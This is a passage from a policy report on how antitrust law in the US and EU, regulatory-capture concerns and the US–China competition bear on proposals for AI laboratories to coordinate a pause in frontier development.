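This is awkward for advocates of an agreed pause, whose main economic argument is that competition makes laboratories neglect safety. A defence lawyer can hardly use that argument in that form, even if economists can take it seriously. The lawyer would do better to stress that a well-designed pause would cover only models that had failed a safety test, whereas the engineers' rule covered every project, dangerous or not. Felstead thinks a court might treat such a pause more charitably because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders, though he wouldn't count on it.

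The 1978 judgment left some room for professional ethics rules. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* explores whether a professional body for AI, comparable to the American Bar Association, could forbid its members to build unsafe systems. Courts might apply the rule of reason if the ban did not directly affect price or output and corrected a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge what they are buying. The ban would then get a fuller hearing, but it could still be struck down. This argument also suits a code of safe engineering better than a ban on training larger models, which would affect output directly.

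The other case involved about a hundred lawyers in Washington who made their living defending poor people at the city's expense. In 1983 they refused to take new cases until the city paid them more. The courts could not manage without them, and the city raised the fees within about two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that better pay had produced better legal representation, but it still held the boycott illegal per se. The Court also rejected the lawyers' argument that they had been exercising free speech and petitioning the government, because they had put pressure on the city by jointly withholding their services.

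AI companies that pause for safety would not be demanding higher prices, so the comparison is imperfect. But the decision makes it risky for them to rely on good motives to defend a type of agreement that the law forbids. It would apply most directly to laboratories that jointly refused to release new models until Congress passed a safety law.

### Four ways to arrange a pause

The legal risk depends heavily on how companies arrange the pause. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme that starts with testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or developing biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models and stops publishing related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same. The developer or an outside auditor then finds out what went wrong and adds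 safeguards, and work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett leave the thresholds open, but they want pauses to be rare because they are so intrusive.

They describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | Who makes the commitment | Who checks compliance | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody; developers face public pressure | The public, helped by whistleblowers | Low |
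| Pausing agreement | Developers, to one another | The developers, with contractual penalties | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer, to the same auditor | The auditor | Between the two |
| Pausing requirements | Nobody; the law imposes the duty | A regulator | None from complying |

Voluntary pausing is legally safe because a Section 1 case requires an agreement. Companies may watch their rivals and adjust to them, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court confirmed that parallel behaviour alone is not a conspiracy. If real laboratories showed the kind of restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model without promising each other anything, Section 1 would probably not apply. But Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of their other versions of pausing, because nobody can make a company continue a voluntary pause when it has a profitable AI model to release.

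The boundary is less clear when companies announce conditions for slowing down. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at the frontier verifiably did the same. That is an offer, and Section 1 does not cover an offer that nobody accepts. But the FTC has a separate power over "unfair methods of competition", which it has used against companies that invite rivals to collude. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, whose executives had told investors on a public call the terms on which they would end a price war. Anthropic's motive is very different, but it also named terms on which it would compete less.

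OpenAI's charter has for years included something similar, a promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project if it comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. The two would then have an agreement under which one of them withdrew from the market. He doubts that the promise will ever take effect, since the charter doesn't define such a project or say how close it must be.

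A pausing agreement carries the greatest antitrust risk. The developers would sign a contract to have their models tested, report failures to each other and stop work. Any developer that carried on would face financial penalties. Alaga and Schuett also suggest that each company could instead make its promise to a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that could make pausing a condition of membership. They imagine that this would avoid the antitrust problem, but stress that they are not antitrust experts.

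Felstead is less confident about intermediaries. Under the mutual-auditor version, a company would have to stop work because a rival's model had failed a test, so the separate contracts would work like a joint restraint. Courts have long been willing to infer a single conspiracy from separate contracts with one intermediary if each company signed on the understanding that its rivals would sign too. In their defense, companies could cite *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, a 2025 decision of the federal appeals court for the western states. Hotels had used the same pricing software, and the court held that competitors' choice of a common supplier was not enough for a Section 1 claim. But the law firm Steptoe notes that the software relied largely on public data and that the hotels were free to ignore its recommendations. An AI auditor would see secret models, and its clients would have promised to follow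 its decisions. The better argument for this version is that the auditor is independent and applies objective tests, which Felstead thinks might persuade a court to use the rule of reason.

His most troubling point for advocates of an agreed pause is that the features that would make it work would also help to prove a case against it. Lawyers who pursue ordinary cartels often spend years looking for the kind of evidence such a pause would create. A firm commitment is evidence of an agreement, and warnings to rivals after a failed test are communications between competitors about when to stop. Inspection reports show who complied, and the penalty clause shows what each company promised.

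To help developers stay within the law, Alaga and Schuett suggest that they make their commitments independently, avoid mentioning plans to pause when they warn each other about a dangerous model, and not retaliate against companies that refuse to take part. A laboratory that followed all this advice would face much less legal risk, but it would have no assurance that its rivals would stop, so the prisoner's dilemma would remain.

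### Does safety work need an exemption?

Several present and former officials think the companies are exaggerating the legal obstacle. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested in September 2026 that existing law could allow cooperation on safety, and promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. His predecessor Jonathan Kanter said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing law was enough to deal with dangerous or defective products. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq collects these statements.

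The companies have taken different positions. The waiver Amodei wants would cover only certain conversations about safety. OpenAI asked Congress in mid-September whether a coordinated slowdown could break antitrust law (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*). Yet its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI's positions are consistent if talking about safety is lawful but agreeing to slow down may not be.

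Mondaq draws much the same line. Companies can usually share technical warnings, incident reports and defensive methods with little legal risk. The risk is greater when they discuss their models' capabilities, release dates, training spending or the pace of innovation. The officials were mostly defending technical cooperation. Kanter also said that AI firms do not need to coordinate to make safe products, which gives little support to an agreed pause. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, said he wanted a strong American AI industry but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

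David Lawrence goes much further than these officials. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. MLex (2026) still described him in March as the antitrust division's policy director, but Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* calls him a former policy director.

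An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that supports a larger, legitimate deal. If a baker sells her shop and promises not to open another across the street for three years, the promise restricts competition, but nobody would pay much for the shop without it. Courts therefore judge the promise along with the sale. *Competitor Collaborations in the Age of AI* (Naranjo, Satia and Pfeiffer, 2026) explains that such a restraint must be reasonably necessary to achieve benefits for competition.

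Suppose three laboratories set up a joint team to test unreleased models, and each promises not to release a model until the team has finished testing it. The promise supports the testing and lasts only as long as it does, so Lawrence's argument seems fairly strong. If they instead agree only not to train larger models for a year, the promise supports no joint project. His claim about output might still be true, since a disaster could destroy far more output than a pause would withhold. But the laboratories would have to persuade a court that the disaster was likely enough, and explain why their argument differed from the engineers'.

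John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, thinks the companies created part of this problem by describing their plans as a slowdown. According to Clubic, he thinks they could have emphasized shared safety protocols and presented later releases as a consequence. Holland & Knight gives similar advice, preferring an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Rewording would not make a deal lawful if its real purpose was delay. But a deal that really left each company to set its own timetable would be lawful partly because it did not guarantee a pause.

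Even cooperation without a pause has drawn antitrust criticism. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing consortium use the company's Mythos model to search critical infrastructure for security flaws. They share technical information and get access to a model that others cannot use. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, cites a ProMarket analysis that argued this arrangement might violate Section 1.

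### Partial shelters and missing guidance

Congress has already relaxed antitrust rules for joint research through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason, and companies can limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages. The act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research information, so a lot of joint safety research could qualify. But Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. It could therefore protect two laboratories that study a dangerous capability together, but not their agreement to stop training models that have it.

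Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to allow output restrictions that are demonstrably linked to reducing risk. Specific events, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, would trigger the restrictions, and the process would be transparent, temporary and open to review. He does not propose a general exemption for the industry.

Computer security offers another model. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, was unlikely to break antitrust law. They distinguished this from sharing prices, costs, output or business plans. In 2015 Congress exempted the sharing of cyber threat information for security purposes from antitrust law. An AI company that finds a way to break another company's safeguards could make a good case for sharing it under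 the same principles. Neither the agencies' statement nor the exemption deals with competitors who tell each other when they will train their next models.

For cooperation more generally, companies used to rely on guidelines that the two agencies issued in 2000. These described "safety zones" within which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration. The zone for research required at least three comparable independent efforts outside the collaboration, and a pause among all the frontier laboratories would not leave that many. The zones also never covered agreements that were illegal per se. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying that the document relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

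In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacing their old guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) urged the agencies to keep the main themes of the old guidelines and to clarify the rule of reason and ancillary restraints. The Mercatus Center asked for greater certainty about several kinds of collaboration, including safety testing. The comment period closed in May, and the agencies had not issued new guidelines when aicentral later reviewed the matter. In September the Justice Department was still considering new guidance on AI safety, according to a press report that Mondaq cites.

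Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department states how it would apply the law to a specific plan. A review would be useful for a joint testing programme, but it might take too long for a company facing an urgent danger. Guidance and review letters also protect companies less than a statute does. They show how federal officials intend to use their powers, and a court may find them persuasive, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue.

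Ferguson is much less open to an exemption than to guidelines. He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption and new regulation together, because he suspects they want protection from new rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose their own structure for talks on AI safety.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

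On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and thereby reduced the value of the subscriptions.

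According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs say that most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably to Amodei's proposals on the day he made them. The plaintiffs trace the agreement to the employees' letter in July, which some senior staff had signed. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Nor do they deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer says it "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety.

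The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement. Publicly supporting an essay does not commit a company to training fewer models, and Altman's specific promise, to admit embedded evaluators, does not restrict output. Musk even doubted that research would slow. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident began before Amodei's essay, and the company had its own obvious reason to pause. To win damages, the subscribers would also have to show that an agreement left them with worse products. But public statements can form part of an agreement, and private messages between the companies could provide evidence of one if the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to see them.

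Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that a federal judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. Such a ruling decides how the claims will proceed, not whether the companies made an illegal agreement. The case was then still a proposed class action, so the subscribers who sued had not yet won the right to represent the rest of the proposed class. The companies are already paying lawyers to defend themselves over a slowdown they may never have agreed on, which lends some support to Felstead's argument that the fear of litigation can discourage cooperation.

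### European law

Companies that carried out an agreed pause in the European Union would also have to comply with EU law, wherever they have their headquarters. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from making agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements to limit production, technical development or investment, and a joint pause could limit all three. Prohibited agreements are void, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

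In July 2021 the Commission applied this rule to German carmakers. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but for more than five years they agreed not to compete on doing so. They also agreed on the size of the fluid tanks. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first cartel the Commission had found that concerned only technical development, without price fixing or a division of customers.

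The carmakers' case matters for AI companies because it shows that an agreement about engineering can be a cartel. The carmakers agreed to make a product dirtier than it could have been, while an AI pause is supposed to make products safer. AI companies could still come close to repeating the offence if they adopted a common safety standard and also agreed not to exceed it. According to Clubic, Roger Alford, a law professor and former Justice Department official, has a related worry that under American law, companies that agreed with each other not to deploy safety measures could be accused of manipulating quality. A shared minimum standard is much easier to defend if every company remains free to do better.

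European law has an explicit exception that might cover an agreement to pause. Under Article 101(3), an agreement is lawful if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999, the Commission applied an earlier version of this exception to an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing and importing their least energy-efficient models. It counted the environmental benefits to society as well as the savings on buyers' electricity bills.

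A narrow pause could resemble the washing-machine agreement. If companies gave up one dangerous kind of training and kept competing on everything else, they could argue that customers would share in the safety benefit with everyone else. They would find it harder to show that a year-long halt to all frontier training left enough competition. They would also have to judge for themselves whether they met the conditions, because the Commission no longer grants individual exemptions in advance as it did in 1999.

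### If the government orders the pause

A statute would avoid most of these difficulties. If Congress required developers to stop when a model passed a dangerous threshold, each company that stopped would be obeying the law, which Felstead regards as plainly different from a conspiracy. The regulator could inspect, warn other developers and punish violations without creating evidence of a cartel. Alaga and Schuett also think the law should eventually require pausing, partly because a legal requirement is the only version of pausing in which a democratically legitimate authority takes part in the decision.

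Informal government support does not make an agreement between competitors lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices pointed out that federal officials had known about and encouraged their programme. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the programme. The kind of government mediation Amodei mentions would therefore need a legal basis. The White House Accord is easier to defend because it does not limit the speed of development. If the companies had added such a limit, the president's signature would probably not have protected them from lawsuits by their customers.

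Companies may also campaign together for a law that would restrain them all. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally protected joint efforts to influence legislation, even when the companies hope to gain a commercial advantage. The subscribers suing the AI companies do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But the Washington lawyers lost their case because they jointly stopped work to get what they wanted from the city. AI companies can jointly ask Congress to order a pause, but they take a serious legal risk if they agree to begin one before Congress acts.

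## Would a pause protect the leading companies from new rivals?

When companies ask Congress to restrain their own industry, economists tend to ask which of them would profit. George Stigler gave the classic reason in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Governments can help established firms, for example by keeping out newcomers and weakening substitutes. A handful of firms share the gains, so each has good reason to pay for lobbyists, while the cost is spread across millions of customers who each lose a little and seldom notice. The rules then come to serve the firms they govern, which economists call regulatory capture. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled which airlines could fly between American states. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) uses the same example against AI companies, noting that in 40 years the board never approved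 a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline).

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the FTC, explained how such rules win public support. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they wanted less drinking, and bootleggers supported them because they wanted a day without legal competitors. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers profited. In AI, the researchers who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists and the companies with a lead to protect would be the bootleggers. An executive who fears AI and owns shares in a leading laboratory could be both.

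### How a pause could freeze market shares

Some costs of regulation are about the same for a large company as for a small one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so $200 million a year is about 0.3% of its annual revenue at that rate. A start-up with revenue of $100 million could not pay that bill. If a pause law required this kind of supervision for every company, it would be a minor expense for Anthropic but would keep the start-up out of the market.

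Licensing makes companies wait for approval before they can sell a model. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the idea of an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues of models awaiting tests and approval (Fortune, 2026). Companies that already have approval can sell while the others wait, so a columnist in The New Indian Express thinks certification would freeze the companies' ranking on the day it began.

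The leaders would also gain from limits on their cheapest competitors, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the cost of Claude Opus 5.5. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of all text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, though Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. A law could exclude open models without mentioning them if it required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, because developers cannot recall downloaded copies. According to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, Anthropic was the only major company that did not sign a 2026 letter supporting open models, although Amodei agreed that they strengthen competition.

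All this assumes that new rivals would otherwise enter the market. Some economists suspect that frontier AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several, because training a model costs a great deal and answering a question costs very little. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue against this view in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. Falling prices support their argument. Yeni Şafak cites figures from the research firm Morningstar showing that the price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. Buyers therefore seem to benefit from a lot of competition, which a pause could reduce.

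### Who makes the charge

FTC chairman Ferguson accused companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption of "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", The Indian Express reported in September. He said this was his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. At another event he said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A moat is an advantage that keeps competitors away. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver, but Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption.

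In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, because they are the frontier and need nobody's permission. He wants them to stop "pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". If they make slowing down conditional on regulation, he will regard the whole campaign as "just another bid for regulatory capture".

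His argument depends on the two companies being a duopoly, which is doubtful. Yeni Şafak notes that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led the market for long. Even in a real duopoly, each company would worry that the other would keep developing AI during a pause. Sacks also points out that the two companies claim to be widening their lead through recursive self-improvement. If they are right, they have less need for protection from new rivals.

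Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the complaint as a smaller competitor. He wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" must not write the rules for AI behind an antitrust waiver. But Gomez has products to sell too. In June he warned that renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk (Nolan, 2026). That message suits Cohere's business, since it sells to governments that want an alternative to American suppliers.

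The critics also distrust the people who would do the checking. Sacks calls METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and investigated the Hugging Face incident, "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative says that METR gets part of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, but notes METR's claim that it takes none from AI companies. Such ties would matter fairly little if METR only reported on Anthropic's own safety promises, since outsiders could discount a report that seemed too kind, but much more if METR decided whether an Anthropic rival could train its next model.

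### The share offerings

In early June 2026, Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation and confidentially filed to go public. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the company then suggested the world should have the option of a pause. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the short interval led observers to connect the company's safety message with its valuation. OpenAI also filed confidentially to go public that summer.

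Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, six weeks after Amodei's essay on pacing. Its shares began trading on 19 November after a record offering of $81.3 billion. They opened at $111.50, above the $83 offer price, and traded at about $95 that afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027. Clubic reports that Altman linked the delay to growing concerns about safety, while Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI wants to see how the market receives Anthropic first.

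A company about to sell shares gains if investors believe that its products are extraordinarily powerful and that new competitors will struggle to enter the market. A credible promise to delay those products brings it no obvious benefit. Anthropic's prospectus lists its safety measures among the risks to investors because they "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The timing is weak evidence either way, because Anthropic was preparing to go public for much of 2026 and almost anything it said about safety that year would have come close enough to the offering to look suspicious.

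### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the European Union in May 2018, restricts what companies may do with personal data and sets large fines for violations. Studies of it provide some of the best measurements of how regulation changes a digital market.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and counting visitors. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for EU residents. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, and market concentration rose by 17%. The researchers measured concentration as the sum of the vendors' squared market shares, so ten equal firms would score 0.1 and two would score 0.5. The increase came mainly from vendors that handle personal data,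 with Google and Facebook gaining share. By the end of 2018 the increase had disappeared overall but persisted in advertising, where regulators were paying most attention.

Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law to six months after it. They found that vendors of all sizes lost business but Google lost relatively less, so its share of important markets grew. Websites outside the law's reach also cut back on vendors, which makes it harder to find a clean comparison group.

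A study of new entry gives more reason to worry about a pause. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that the privacy law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the launch of new ones. Existing companies can recover from a shock within months, as the vendors did, but later measures of market share leave out companies that were never founded.

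These findings support the part of the capture argument about fixed costs, although Google gained without anyone capturing the EU. They apply only loosely to AI, because the GDPR covered a vast number of businesses, many of them tiny, while a pause on frontier training would directly bind perhaps a dozen developers. A start-up that builds software on another company's model would not have to comply with anything. The closest parallel is probably in how customers behave. Websites that feared fines kept the best-known vendors, and a hospital or bank that feared liability might likewise buy only from AI companies that a regulator had already approved.

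### Three designs

The effect on rivals varies so much with the design of the pause that a general answer is not worth much.

| Design | Likely winners | Likely losers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leaders stop | Followers, open-model developers and customers who want lower prices | The leaders |
| Nobody may train above a compute limit | Owners of existing models that exceed the limit | Well-funded challengers close to the limit |
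| Developers need a licence for large training runs | Companies that get licences early | New companies and open-model developers |

If only the leaders stop, their followers can catch up. The research institute Epoch AI, cited by Yeni Şafak, puts open models about four months behind closed ones. If the leaders stopped for a year and everyone else kept their present speed, open models would catch up in about four months. They might take longer in practice, because followers learn much from the leaders' models, partly by training on their answers. If the pause then applied to each follower as it reached the frontier, several companies would end up selling models of similar ability and would have to compete on price. Otherwise, the lead would pass to companies that had made no promises about safety. Anthropic has warned about this outcome (The Irish Times, 2026), which would also be bad for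 its business.

A compute limit for everyone seems fairer, and it doesn't restrict small developers who stay below it, but it could give the leader a permanent advantage if existing models stay on sale. Suppose the leader has trained a model with 100 units of computing power and keeps selling it after the law sets a limit of 50. If training methods become twice as efficient every year, a rival could match the model after one year with its permitted 50 units. But a regulator who wants to hold capability steady will have to halve the limit to 25 by then, so the rival will never catch up. Legislators could prevent this by setting the limit above the computing power used for the best existing model, so that others could match it, or by applying the same restrictions to models already on sale.

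The leading companies would still have some advantages under a fair limit. They could use the time to improve their products and sign up customers. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so it would also have a great deal of computing power ready when the limit was lifted.

A licence to train comes closest to Stigler's theory because officials would decide who may enter. It also has the most potential to improve on a blanket stop, since a new company with a safe method could get permission to proceed. The history of airlines shows that governments can regulate safety without shutting out new companies. From 1978 Congress dismantled the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares but kept safety certification, and new airlines entered the market. An AI licence would be less likely to harm competition if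 officials judged applications only on safety, charged fees in proportion to revenue and gave existing companies no say in whether a rival was needed. The regulator should also employ the evaluators itself. The New Indian Express points out that bank examiners, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work for the supervisor and not for the bank.

### Telling capture from sincere restraint

An advocate with something to gain can still be right. Bootleggers profited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, but their profits were not evidence that alcohol was harmless. Opponents of regulation have interests too. According to The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI telephoned the president in August and blocked a proposed self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. Meta and SpaceXAI compete with those laboratories, and Nvidia sells the chips that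 a pause would leave idle.

The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in March is weak evidence against the regulatory capture argument. The same columnist counts it as an objection because companies don't usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. But the Pentagon would probably not be issuing the licences, and a company out of favour with one department can still hope to influence a law in Congress.

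How much a leading company would lose from a pause depends on whether its competitors pause too. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), explains that laboratories recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. A laboratory that paused alone would therefore lose a great deal of income, so few would do it insincerely. But models lose sales because better ones appear. If the whole industry paused, Anthropic's newest model would stay competitive for longer, and the company might lose little of its present income.

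Anthropic could probably survive a year's pause that would bankrupt a smaller competitor. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion more from the offering, while $69.8 billion of its commitments are due within twelve months. It would still lose the growth that investors have paid for.

Anthropic's conduct so far is mixed. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to stop training if its safety work fell too far behind. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. But Anthropic also disclosed in its IPO prospectus, for which it is legally answerable, that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That is real restraint, though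 its value as evidence depends on how long the delay lasted and how much the company lost by it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the same prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and committing the company to little pacing beyond embedded evaluators unless the rest of the industry joins in.

Amodei went further on the day of the listing. "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems," he wrote, for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe, without bending to business or political pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes no condition about what rivals do. The founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes, so public shareholders can neither stop them from keeping this promise nor hold them to it. If a rival releases a stronger model and Anthropic still withholds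 an unsafe one, that decision will be hard to explain with the capture theory.

The details of the rules a company lobbies for also reveal its motives. Amodei wants rules for "all US frontier AI companies", which would exempt start-ups but cover large rivals that prefer not to slow down. Townhall criticises his essay for leaving out product liability, the one form of regulation whose cost would grow with Anthropic's own sales. A company that mainly wanted safety should be willing to accept liability, restrictions on its existing models and evaluators it did not choose. If a company opposed all three while supporting licences for others, Ferguson's suspicion would look justified.

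Share prices may soon provide further evidence. If investors expect a pause law to shut out competitors, Anthropic's shares should rise on days when such a law unexpectedly becomes more likely, and its challengers' shares should fall. If Anthropic's shares fall too, investors expect the law to cost the company more than any protection is worth. This test is rough because many of the challengers are not listed and Meta's share price depends mostly on advertising.

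## Would a pause hand the lead to rival countries?

An American pause law would not bind laboratories in China. President Trump rejected Amodei's plan with the words "whoever wins AI wins", which implied that second place is worth nothing. On that view, a country that stops while another continues has already lost. Scott Bessent, his Treasury secretary, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote a similar objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute pointed to Alibaba's road map towards superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion, and warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

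These remarks reflect several worries. One is that a country can pause safely only until its rival catches up. Another is that a country that carries on would have the newest models for its companies and army, while still being able to read any safety research the pausing country publishes. Laboratories may also move their work to countries where it is still legal.

Relocation looks like the smallest of these problems for now. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%, leaving about 5% for everyone else. A laboratory that left the United States would leave most of the world's AI chips behind, and the US government could forbid it to take more chips abroad. This barrier would weaken over several years as other countries built data centres.

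A country that keeps developing AI while others pause gains less than it might seem, because if it loses control of an AI, it suffers along with everyone else. The more immediate problem is how far ahead the pausing country is.

### How long the lead would last

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. It later estimated that open models are about four months behind closed ones, which is a rough check on the first estimate because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models.

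Some writers think China is much further behind. mtslive's *America First* claims that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore slow down by itself. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations takes a middle view in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Part of the disagreement is about measurement, because public tests compare released models and a laboratory may have a stronger unreleased one.

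A country that pauses AI development alone can delay its progress only by the length of its lead before a rival catches up. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and China keeps its present speed. If American laboratories stop, China catches up in seven months. If they slow to half speed, China catches up in fourteen months, but they make seven months' worth of progress in that time, so the delay is still seven months. The delay could be longer if Chinese laboratories depend on learning from American models and slow down when no new ones appear.

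| China's speed | American speed | Months until China draws level | Months of delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Stopped | 7 | 7 |
| Unchanged | Half | 14 | 7 |
| Half | Stopped | 14 | 14 |
| Half | A quarter | 28 | 21 |

The speeds are invented, but the pattern holds for any lead. If the rival continues at full speed, the leader can gain a delay exactly as long as its lead, whether it stops or only slows down. If the rival is slower, the leader gains more time by slowing down than by stopping. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which a seven-month lead cannot provide unless China slows down as well. The usable time is even shorter, because a laboratory needs months to start up again and no government would wait until the last day. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk proposing a global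 treaty, estimates that racing ahead of China would provide only a couple of months for safety work.

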